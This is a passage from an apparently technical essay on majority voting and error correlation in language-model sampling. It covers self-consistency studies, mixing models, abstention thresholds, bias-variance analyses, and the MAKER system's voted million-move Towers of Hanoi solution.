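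Liu calculates the range of majority-vote accuracies they allow. With 80% accuracy and ρ = 0.5625, a three-vote majority can be right anywhere from 77.9% to 85.8% of the time. As the number of votes grows without limit, the range widens to between 66% and 94%. These bounds apply only to strict majorities for the right answer, so a plurality vote can exceed the upper bounds when the wrong answers differ from one another.

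The range is more useful when errors are rare. Anchan and Sen prove that the limiting error rate is at most

ρp(1 − p) / (ρp(1 − p) + (½ − p)²)

If p is 5.5% and ρ is 0.12, the shared-shock floor is 0.7% and the upper bound on the error rate of a large vote is 3.1%. The paper uses this bound to compare many samples with a single call that spends the same total effort on longer reasoning. If longer reasoning can never get the error rate below 4%, a large enough vote will do better, whatever the pattern of correlation. If longer reasoning can reach 2%, which method does better depends on that pattern.

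### Mixing different models

A question's success rate can differ between models. Suppose a second model also has 80% accuracy, but a different 20% of questions are hard for it. If each vote comes from either model at random, it is right 57.5% of the time on a question that is hard for one of them, and 95% of the time on the other 60% of questions. The right answer is now the most likely vote on every question, so accuracy approaches 100% as votes are added. It rises slowly because 57.5% is close to one half, and three votes give only 84.0%. If the same questions are hard for both models and both most often give the same wrong answers, mixing them does not improve accuracy.

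Adding a weaker model can also change the most common answer from right to wrong. If a strong model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time, an equal mixture of their samples is right 45% of the time. If only one wrong answer is possible, the majority vote then converges to it as the number of samples grows. Weaker models can lower accuracy even when all the models are independent. A majority vote of three independent models with accuracies of 95%, 60% and 60% is correct 81.6% of the time, compared with 95% for the best model alone.

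Some jury theorems seem to favour mixed groups. *More, better or different?* (2024) explains that a jury with unequal members can beat a uniform jury with the same average competence. For instance, a majority vote of independent jurors with accuracies of 100%, 80% and 60% is right 92% of the time, compared with 89.6% for three jurors at 80%. This is a weaker argument for mixing models when one can choose among them, because the first juror alone would be right 100% of the time.

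Giving better models more weight reduces the problem. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) finds that such weighting can make the theorem hold for independent voters even if the weights reflect competence imperfectly. For language models, *Best-of-∞* (2025) chooses the weights using the limit of infinitely many samples. In that limit, only how often each model gives each answer matters, so choosing the weights becomes a standard optimisation problem.

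Varying the prompt involves the same trade-off. Liu tested a small model that received one of eight wordings of each question at random. Three votes raised its accuracy from 76.5% to 81.2%, but a single call with the plain wording was right 84.3% of the time. Varying the wording increased the gain from voting mainly because it made each vote less accurate.

Nitarach's competition results suggest something similar, though less clearly. Eight votes with the original prompt solved 39.3 of 50 problems on average, and an equal mixture of four prompts solved 38. Two milder mixtures solved 40. Each mixture had only one run, and the original prompt's score varied by about 1.7 problems between runs, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

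### Abstaining when the votes disagree

A voter can also answer only when enough samples agree. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues distinguish three measures of this kind of voter. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions it answers correctly, *yield* is the share it answers at all, and *trust* is the share of its answers that are right. A stricter agreement threshold can never raise accuracy, because it only removes answers. It can raise trust by removing a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

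In the worked example, with five votes and only one possible wrong answer per question, the results are:

| Votes that must agree | Accuracy | Wrong answers given | Answers withheld | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 81.1% | 18.9% | 0% | 81.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 78.3% | 14.7% | 6.9% | 84.2% |
| 5 of 5 | 61.9% | 6.6% | 31.5% | 90.4% |

Requiring all five votes to agree removes about two-thirds of the wrong answers, but also about a quarter of the right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens to the questions left unanswered. A hospital could pass them to a person, but an automatic process that always needs an answer would have to get one another way.

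Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues tested abstention on 500 reports about heart patients. When a small model extracted the severity of a leaking heart valve, a single answer was right 70% of the time. Ordinary voting raised this to 74%, while the strictest thresholds raised trust to 93%. On multiplication problems, voting did not improve accuracy over a single model, but stricter thresholds raised trust from 61% to 88%.

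More votes make an agreement threshold more precise. In the worked example, with a very large number of samples, the leading answer has a 95% share on easy questions and an 80% share on hard ones. Requiring 90% agreement would then withhold the answer to every hard question and answer every easy one correctly. But if the model gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time on the hard questions, any threshold low enough to accept the easy answers would also accept those errors.

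## Measurements of voting on questions with known answers

A plurality vote over samples from one language model is usually called *self-consistency*. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2022 in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had a model write out its reasoning before answering, drew 40 samples per question at a temperature above zero, ignored the reasoning and kept the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%.

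Such a large gain could be read as evidence that errors are independent. An arithmetic problem has one right answer and many wrong ones, so if the wrong attempts give different answers, the right answer should get the most votes. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) describes the method as assuming that samples disagree when a model is unsure, so that agreement is evidence that an answer is right.

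But the same figures are evidence against independence across questions. If PaLM had had a 56.5% chance of solving each problem, with its errors scattered over many wrong answers, a vote among 40 answers would have solved nearly all the problems. The vote failed on a quarter of them, presumably because PaLM's most common answer to most of those was wrong.

### Whether wrong answers coincide

Althoubi measured how much a model's wrong answers scatter, and whether reasoning changes this. Reasoning models are usually also trained differently from ordinary ones, which makes comparisons hard to interpret. Alibaba's Qwen3 models avoid this problem because a setting turns reasoning on or off without changing the trained network. Althoubi tested two sizes of Qwen3 (8 and 32 billion parameters) in both modes, plus four other models. Each of these eight setups answered 1,171 problems eight times, for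 a total of 74,944 samples.

The measure is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, are identical. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, this is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For example, if the wrong answers are 12, 12, 12, 7 and 30, then C = (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3. The table gives the averages for the two Qwen3 models. The first three benchmarks contain mathematics problems with open answers, and the other two are multiple-choice tests.

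| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (4 options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on than with it off. Even with reasoning off, they were far from random. If errors were spread evenly over the wrong options, C would be about 0.33 for questions with four options and 0.11 for questions with ten.

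A model that reasons makes fewer mistakes, so its remaining errors may come from unusual problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems, and the other nine gave the same result, with a median increase of 0.124. This is good evidence for these two models, but they belong to one family and the ten comparisons are not independent.

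On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors made with one sample, both for the reasoning models and for the others. This raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models, which were already right about 95% of the time, and by 3.5 for the others. Turning reasoning on made wrong answers more alike, which hurts voting, but it also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14%, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

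Althoubi also tried giving more weight to samples that looked more confident, judging confidence by token probabilities, the length of the reasoning and other signals. Weighting did not beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, benchmark and model after a correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time. In the 8B model, a high probability for the answer's tokens was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with errors when it was on.

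### Questions on which voting hurts

Voting lowers accuracy on any question where the model's most common answer is wrong but the model is sometimes right. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) counted how often this happens on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question at least 64 times. A question "backfires" if a vote over 64 samples is less likely to be right than a single sample.

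Bahuguna explored the idea on 47 questions, then predicted that at least a third of the other 151 would backfire. Of those 151, 60% backfired for Qwen and 66% for Llama. Over all 198 questions, the rates were 57% and 66%.

Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The average can rise even when accuracy falls on most questions, because the gains can be larger than the losses. If the model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, voting can lower accuracy on it by at most 10 points, but if the model is right 55% of the time, voting can raise accuracy by up to 45 points. On the held-out questions alone, Qwen scored 31.8% with either one sample or 64.

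Choosing the best number of votes for each question would have raised accuracy much further, to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These upper bounds are too high, because the same samples were used to choose the number of votes and to score the result. Bahuguna estimates the true possible gain over a single sample at 10 to 14 points. Achieving this gain would require a way to tell which questions to vote on without knowing the answers.

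Agreement among the samples was not a reliable sign that the answer was correct. On questions where Qwen's samples agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, lower than on questions where its samples agreed least. Bahuguna tried stopping after eight samples if at least three-quarters agreed and drawing 64 otherwise. This used about a third fewer samples and barely changed accuracy. In the heart-valve reports described earlier, stricter agreement thresholds did raise trust, so whether agreement is informative depends on the task and the model.

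The probability of the final answer letter was no better, since for a given question it looked equally high in right and wrong samples. Even when a Qwen sample disagreed with the majority, the median probability of the letter it chose was at least several hundred million times that of the next-best letter. By that point the sample has already written out its reasoning, and the letter probably follows from it.

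Both models date from 2024, and Llama's accuracy was barely above the 25% that guessing would give. Voting can be expected to backfire often when questions are this hard for a model, because its most common answer is usually wrong. There is some evidence of the same problem in a stronger model. According to Althoubi, Ding (2026) found that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where over 80% of its samples agreed. But students submitted those runs without recording the exact version of the model, so the number is only a rough guide.

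Ding also found that some of the agreement between samples came from the position of the options, so a preference for option B, for example, can look like a well-supported answer. When the options changed order between samples, majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29%.

### Trying to make the attempts differ

In the competition described in the previous section, Nitarach gave samples of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b different instructions so that they would be less likely to make the same mistakes. He found no clear gain over the original prompt's average of 39.3 problems out of 50.

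The likely reason is that the alternative prompts were worse. When all eight attempts at each problem used the same alternative, the scores were 37 for starting with small cases, 39 for working backwards and 36 for classifying the problem first. A prompt to write code first scored a promising 41, but repeat runs scored 38 and 34.

The most direct test of prompt variety used a temperature of 0.5, at which samples should be more alike and different prompts should therefore help more. The original prompt scored 38 and an equal mixture of four prompts scored 36. Each setting had only one run, so a small benefit is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

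Nitarach also cites the competition's organisers, who found that the same model solves about 45.5 of the problems at least once in 20 attempts. Nitarach attributes the gap between this figure and the voting scores to right answers that lost the vote. That can explain only part of the gap, because the voting system made eight attempts per problem, and some right answers would have appeared only in another twelve.

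### Different models, similar mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the published answers of every pair among several hundred models on multiple-choice questions. They counted only questions that both models got wrong, since two good models will often agree simply because both are right.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
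|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more, by 2 to 7 percentage points, and so did models with the same architecture, by about 8 points. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Using models from two companies therefore doesn't guarantee that the models are different.

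More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after allowing for company and architecture. According to Kim and colleagues, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, with a measure that adjusts for accuracy and uses the probabilities that models assign to each option.

Some of this trend may come from the questions. Two excellent models are both wrong on only a small set of questions, and a larger share of these probably have misleading wording or a mistake in the answer key than of the questions two weak models both miss. Althoubi could compare both modes on the same problems, but Kim and colleagues' measure uses a different set of questions for each pair of models. The cause makes little difference to an engineer combining strong models if their remaining errors still coincide.

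*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5% of the questions, while a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%. Some of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models had not received, and one had an inconsistent answer option, so not every shared error was a failure of legal knowledge.

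Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, because the models fail together. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model scored 74.6%, so voting was a good choice for anyone who did not know which model was best. The vote lost to the best model partly because the two weakest models, which scored below 60%, counted as much as Gemini.

They also point out that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group "knows" the answer. The figure is very weak evidence for this, because 15 random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

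### Learning which models to trust

A vote can give better models more weight, but measuring which models are better normally takes questions with known answers. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, estimate reliability from the pattern of agreement alone. Their method starts with a guess at each model's reliability and uses it to calculate how probable each proposed answer is. It then resets each model's reliability to the average probability of the answers that model gave, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. A model with estimated reliability π gets the weight

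w = ln(πm / (1 − π))

where m is the number of rival answers to the question. With three rivals, a model that is 80% reliable has a weight of 2.48 and one that is 40% reliable has a weight of 0.69, so the better model outvotes three of the weaker ones.

They tested nine models of up to 3 billion parameters on 1,560 questions:

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain vote, one answer per model | 63.0% |
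| Best single model | 75.0% |
| Sum of each model's answer shares over eight samples, equal weights | 71.4% |
| The same, with weights estimated from agreement | 76.9% |
| The same, with weights from known answers | 76.2% |

The plain vote scored 12 points below the best model. Most of that loss disappeared when each model divided its vote among its answers in proportion to how often it gave each one. For example, a model that gave one answer in five samples and another in three would split its vote between them instead of giving it all to the first.

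The estimated weights did as well as weights based on known answers, which is impressive. The combined system's overall gain of roughly 2 points over the best single model is less impressive, because about 1.5 of those points came from the 120 GSM8K problems, where it did 20 points better. On subjects where the best model was already strong, the combined system only matched it.

The method also assumes that the models err independently given the right answer. Rozza and colleagues found that the models agreed on wrong answers more often than independent errors would produce, although accounting for shared mistakes in the calculation slightly lowered accuracy. The system was on average 99% confident in its answers but right 77% of the time, so its confidence is not a safe basis for deciding when to abstain. Models that share a misconception could also receive high weights because they agree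 with each other.

### Consistent error and varying error

Statisticians split the error of a repeated prediction into *bias*, the part that remains when one averages all the attempts, and *variance*, the scatter of the attempts around their average. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this to language models:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Researchers wanted to know whether more capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They measured what they call error-incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance.

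They used several versions of the formula, and squared error is the easiest to follow. Write the right answer to a two-option question as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1). If a model is right with probability q, its average answer is (q, 1 − q), and

- the error is 2(1 − q)
- the squared bias is 2(1 − q)²
- the variance is 2q(1 − q).

A model that is right 20% of the time has an error of 1.6, of which 1.28 is bias and 0.32 is variance. Its error-incoherence is 20%.

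In this two-option case, variance's share of the squared error on a single question always equals q. Over a set of questions, the share is a(1 − ρ), where a is average accuracy and ρ is the error correlation from the previous section. In that section's worked example, a is 80% and ρ is 0.5625, so variance makes up 35% of the squared error.

Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3. The tasks were multiple-choice tests, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The variance share was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer. Within a question, samples with more reasoning than the median also had a larger variance share than the rest, although both groups were about equally accurate.

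The effect of model size varied with the task and its difficulty. For Qwen3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, larger models had a lower variance share on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share stayed level or rose with model size, but the trend was noisy. In a toy problem where small networks learned to imitate an optimisation procedure, bias fell faster than variance as network size increased.

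The finding about long reasoning need not conflict with Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes errors more alike, because the two studies measure different things. Althoubi compares wrong answers only with other wrong answers, whereas variance also includes switching between right and wrong answers. If a model is right 70% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, its wrong answers always match, yet 70% of its squared error is variance. Also, Althoubi switched reasoning on and off, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer with shorter reasoning.

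### Averaging is not voting

Hägele and colleagues drew 320 samples from o4-mini for each GPQA question, formed groups of up to 32, and averaged each option's probability across the samples in a group. Variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of samples in a group, and bias did not change. They expected this from theory, since averaging random draws always has this effect.

Voting removes variance, but it also changes bias, lowering it when the correct answer is the most common one and raising it when a wrong answer is. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one wrong answer 80% of the time, averaging settles on those proportions, and the squared bias stays at 1.28. A vote settles on the wrong answer every time, which raises the squared bias to 2. On a question the model gets right 95% of the time, a vote lowers the squared bias from 0.005 to zero.

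### The dispute over the measure

The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the variance share has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with tiny errors can score as highly incoherent if most of that error is variance, and a broken model that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent. The post also argues that the results on model size are mixed and tend to go against the paper's emphasis. A commenter adds that a good poker player has to vary their play, which the measure could count as noise.

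*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the raw data and reports that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend with model size. The two-option formula shows how this can happen. If a larger model raises the success rate on a question from 60% to 90%, the chance that two of its samples agree rises from 52% to 82%, so it is more consistent. But its variance share also rises, from 60% to 90%, which makes it look less coherent.

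Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, conceded in reply that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy but defended the paper. He argued that the measure is meant to describe the kind of errors a model makes, separately from their number, and that simple measurements are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. He called the result on model size complex and the result on task length extremely robust. The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

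The objection about accuracy is serious for the results on model size, but it does not explain the result on task length. Questions with longer reasoning had lower accuracy, which in the two-option case would by itself reduce the variance share, yet the share rose. Voting can remove more of the error when more of it comes from variance, if the answers can be compared and the right one is the most common. Hägele and colleagues point out that voting is often impractical when a model acts in the world, because the model cannot go back and try again.

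### Where extra votes still pay

Voting most clearly improves accuracy on questions that a model can usually answer but sometimes gets wrong by accident, such as school arithmetic for models in 2022 or MATH-500 for today's smaller models. Strong models have fewer questions of this kind. Graham and colleagues asked models 175 short, clear questions 20 times each and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. The standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including recent ones, averaged the equivalent of only 1.06 positions per question. Many of the questions were about values or advice, so this agreement does not show that the answers were right, but it does mean that voting would rarely change them.

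Even when a strong model's samples differ, a vote may not help much. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering*, Saluru (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro questions about short films whose answers never appear on screen. A vote over three runs scored 77.4%, compared with 78.5% for an ordinary single call. The difference is about two answers out of 172, so it is safer to conclude that voting over three runs brought no visible benefit than to conclude, as Saluru does, that voting hurts.

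The runs were more useful for finding doubtful questions. In a larger set of 1,001 questions, the three runs disagreed on 207, and Saluru sent only those to Claude Opus 4.8. Accuracy rose from 67.0% for the best single Gemini run to 68.4%, a net gain of about 14 questions. The gain is modest and comes from one benchmark, and the method cannot help when Gemini gives the same wrong answer three times. But it avoids the main weakness of the 15-model vote on Colombian law, because the second model's answer is used only where the Gemini runs disagree.

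A better model often helps more than extra votes. On MATH-500, the models without reasoning started at 84% to 90% and gained 3.5 points on average from eight votes, but still scored below a reasoning model's single answer, at about 95%. A reasoning model writes much more text per answer, so it may not use less computation than voting. In Nitarach's competition, the smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31 with eight votes, about eight problems fewer than the larger model with eight votes. Increasing the smaller model's votes to 32 reduced its score to 26, because the attempts shared a fixed amount of time and each became less accurate.

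It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to the best current systems. The highest rates of harm come from two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Rozza and colleagues' largest model had 3 billion. Hägele and colleagues did their work in the summer of 2025. The studies of stronger commercial models used one answer from each model, as in the Colombian test, or three runs of one model, as in Saluru's study. None of them drew dozens of votes from a leading model on hard questions with open answers, where wrong answers can vary the most and a plurality vote is most likely to help.

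## Long chains of model calls with a vote at every step

The earlier example of a 100-step chain showed why voting at every step is better than voting on the finished results. In much longer chains, voting on the finished results becomes practically impossible.

Suppose a model gets each move of a puzzle right 99.78% of the time, and the answer is the full list of moves. If the puzzle takes 1,000 moves, the whole list is right 11% of the time, which is often enough for a plurality vote over many attempts to select it. At 10,000 moves, only about one list in 3.7 billion is right, and repeated attempts would practically never produce the same list twice. Voting on one move at a time keeps the answers short enough to match, and a mistake that loses the vote never reaches the next step.

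### A race to a lead of k votes

Meyerson and colleagues used this idea in MAKER, the system that solved their million-move puzzle, a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a stopover and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading models had to give the whole solution. They usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate then fell to zero.

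MAKER makes a fresh model call for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model replies with the next move and the position it leads to. An ordinary program repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other, then puts the winning position into the prompt for the next move. The program discards any reply that is too long or badly formatted and calls the model again.

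To find how often this race picks the right answer, suppose that a call gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. This is the worst case, because scattered errors are easier to outvote. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so these are also the odds of the right answer winning the race. A step therefore succeeds with probability

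1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and a chain of s independent steps succeeds with probability

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)^(−s)

The table applies this law to 1,048,575 steps with an error rate of 0.22% per call.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that every step is right | Average calls per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 2.01 |
| 3 | 98.9% | 3.01 |
| 4 | 99.998% | 4.02 |

Raising the lead k by one allows a chain about 450 times longer with the same chance of success, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But the result is sensitive to the error rate. At 0.1% per call, a chain with a lead of two would succeed 35% of the time. At 10%, a 95% chance of success would require a lead of eight and about ten calls per step.

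A race also uses calls more efficiently than a fixed number of votes. A majority of five calls at every step would complete the chain 89% of the time. A race to a lead of three would complete it more often with only about three calls per step, because most steps end after three identical answers and the program makes more calls only when the answers differ. Statisticians call this kind of procedure a sequential test.

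Meyerson and colleagues also calculate that, for a given k, making m moves per call instead of one raises the cost by a factor of about 1/p^(m−1), because more and more attempts match no other attempt and have to be discarded. With the same error rate, the factor is 1.2 for 100 moves per call, 9 for 1,000 and 3.7 billion for 10,000. The calculation assumes that the cost of a call is proportional to the number of moves, but a program that asks for one move at a time has to send the same instructions a million times. The case against making many moves per call is therefore very strong for thousands of moves, but much weaker for a few dozen.

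### The million-move run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on randomly selected steps. Error rates hardly changed as they added disks, and some small models without reasoning made about as few errors as more advanced reasoning models. They chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which had the lowest expected cost among the commercial models, and calculated that k = 3 would give at least a 95% chance of success. They sampled the first vote on each step at a temperature of zero and the rest at 0.1.

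The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. One success is weak evidence that the true success rate is 98.9%, since a system that worked only half the time could easily succeed once. The votes on individual steps are better evidence, because the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the third round, as the theory predicts.

The theory assumes that every step has the same error rate. To check this, the team ran the model twice on the same 10,000 sampled steps and found no step that was wrong both times. This result fits the assumption, but the test is weak because, at an error rate of 0.22%, each run contains only about 22 errors. If a step that failed once had a 13% chance of failing again, the test would still have a 5% chance of finding no repeated failure.

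The full run, a much larger test, revealed shared errors. If all steps had been equally hard, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. They were both wrong on many more when the program accepted replies of up to 2,048 tokens and tried to repair bad formatting. Discarding suspect replies removed some of these double errors.

Discarding replies hardly changed the average error rate. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly one in 1,000 for shorter ones, but long replies were rare. They mattered because they tended to occur on the same steps. On step 539,011, for example, one reply treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 was on top of it. It then found three legal moves, although there should have been only one according to the instructions, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached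 the token limit. For the final run, the team set the limit at 750 tokens.

Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Two competing answers moved disk 13 instead, because they misidentified the bottom disk on another peg as the top one. Both gave the same move but wrote the resulting position differently, so the program counted them as separate candidates. Comparing only the moves would have combined the wrong votes. In extra samples drawn afterwards, the right answer kept extending its lead, so voting could still solve this unusually hard step.

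### What the experimenters supplied

Meyerson and colleagues, rather than the language model, divided the task into single moves and supplied a complete strategy in every prompt: if the previous move did not involve disk 1, move disk 1 one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that leaves disk 1 alone. They could compare answers by exact matching because every step has one right answer in a fixed format. An ordinary program counted the votes and carried the position from one call to the next. It also rejected any position in which one of the 20 disks was missing or appeared twice, so it checked content as well as format.

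In the older theory's terms, MAKER uses modular redundancy with a perfect voter. It resembles Lyons and Vanderkulk's divided computer, but their voters could fail, which limited how finely they could usefully divide the machine. MAKER's voting program almost never fails, so the finest available division is the best.

Von Neumann's problem was harder because the components that counted the votes were as unreliable as the rest. If a model call counted MAKER's votes and picked the wrong winner 0.22% of the time, no value of k could reduce the error per step below 0.22%, and the million-move chain would almost certainly fail. MAKER is therefore not evidence that a system made entirely of language model calls can correct its own errors.

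In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b calculate MD5, a function that turns a text into a 128-bit code, through 196 dependent steps. One copy of the model, the driver, carried the state by copying four 32-bit numbers from each step to the next, and it also decided which operation came next. In one version, ordinary code did the arithmetic perfectly. On the more successful of two services that ran the model, 34 runs produced a final code, of which 21 were right. Another 71 runs produced none, though some of these were development runs that the experimenters had stopped.

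In another version, other copies of the model did the arithmetic, and a majority vote over three samples decided the result of each operation. The vote removed almost all the arithmetic errors. Most of the remaining failures came from the driver, which had no vote and put the numbers in the wrong order or skipped steps. In seven long runs it skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the calculation's 64 rounds. Some runs did succeed, and Pai and Xian treat their results as evidence that a model can manage a long procedure without a program in charge.

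### The minimum number of calls

MAKER's cost grows slightly faster than the number of steps, because longer chains need a larger lead. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove that some such increase is unavoidable if the system can only sample and vote. In the worst case, the number of model calls must be of the order of

nγ⁻² log(n/δ)

where n is the number of steps, γ is the gap in probability between the right answer to a step and the most likely wrong one, and δ is the permitted chance that the whole chain fails. A plurality vote at each step needs a number of calls of the same order, as long as the number of possible wrong answers stays bounded.

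The proof uses a chain of choices between two branches of a tree. The correct branch is slightly more likely to win each vote, but what follows a wrong choice looks just like the correct path, so nothing later reveals the mistake. The system can take any number of samples at each choice but cannot go back.

For γ up to one half, Zhao and colleagues show that such a chain needs at least n/(4γ²) × ln(n/(8δ)) calls on average. Suppose the right answer has a 60% share and the wrong one 40%, so γ is 0.2, and the chain may fail 1% of the time. The minimum is then 59 calls per step for 1,000 steps and 102 for a million. For the shorter chain, MAKER's race would need a lead of 29 and about 145 calls per step, which is less than three times the minimum. The gap γ matters far more than the length, because halving γ quadruples the minimum per step, while making the chain a thousand times longer less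 than doubles it.

The bound holds only without feedback. A reliable check on each answer would remove the logarithmic factor.

### Steps that the model usually gets wrong

As on single questions, voting fails on any step where the model's most common answer is wrong, and one such step is enough to ruin an otherwise correct chain. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a step 60% of the time and the right answer the other 40%, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right answer only 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten reduces that to less than 2%.

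*LEAD*, the closest thing to an independent test of MAKER's method, found this problem. It tests making one step per call on two puzzles, with and without voting until one answer is three votes ahead. In the Towers of Hanoi, the reasoning model o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any step with up to 12 disks, which agrees with Meyerson and colleagues' finding that voting suits this puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, the other puzzle, n red and n blue checkers have to change sides on a row with one empty cell. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so even 13 checkers of each colour need only 195, while the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi needs over five thousand times as many.

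The table shows how often o4-mini completed it. The last column is for a method that looks several moves ahead.

| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One call per step | With voting | With voting and lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Most steps had almost no errors, but from 12 checkers upward o4-mini got a few steps wrong more than half the time. The results for GPT-5.2 are even clearer evidence that chain length was not the problem. As the number of checkers of each colour rose from 13 to 17, its success rate with voting was 20%, 100%, 0%, 96% and 0%. A chain's success depended on whether it included a position that this model usually got wrong.

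The lookahead method first takes several votes on the next move and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they differ, it asks the model for the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and votes on what those longer answers imply for the current step. An answer that starts one move earlier may get a hard step right because the model reaches it in the middle of a sequence. At 12 checkers, the method used more than four times as many tokens as plain voting. It cannot help when all the initial votes agree on a wrong answer. Avoiding this on the longest GPT-5.2 puzzles required raising the number of initial votes to 70.

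Most of the errors in Checkers Jumping came from writing down the new position, not from choosing the move. When o4-mini had to copy a long run of identical red checkers, it often left one out, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. An ordinary program could update the board without such mistakes, but the experiment deliberately ruled out tools. In practice, the designer may be able to remove some of the steps where voting fails by giving the model less to do. The hard steps also differed between models, so mixing models might help, although nobody has tested that on this puzzle.

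Error rates are also uneven on tasks other than Checkers Jumping. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 modular calculations and found that its error rate varied sharply from one state to another, so a single value of p did not describe the results.

### Tasks without a known division into steps

Meyerson and colleagues answer two objections to using the Towers of Hanoi as a test. The first is that a short program can solve the puzzle. They agree, but say they wanted to find out whether a system of model calls can carry out a long procedure, and the puzzle is convenient for this because its length is adjustable and every right answer is known. The second is that real tasks usually tolerate a few mistakes. They reply that some safety-critical tasks do not, and that requiring perfection exposes rare errors that a test that allowed some mistakes would miss.

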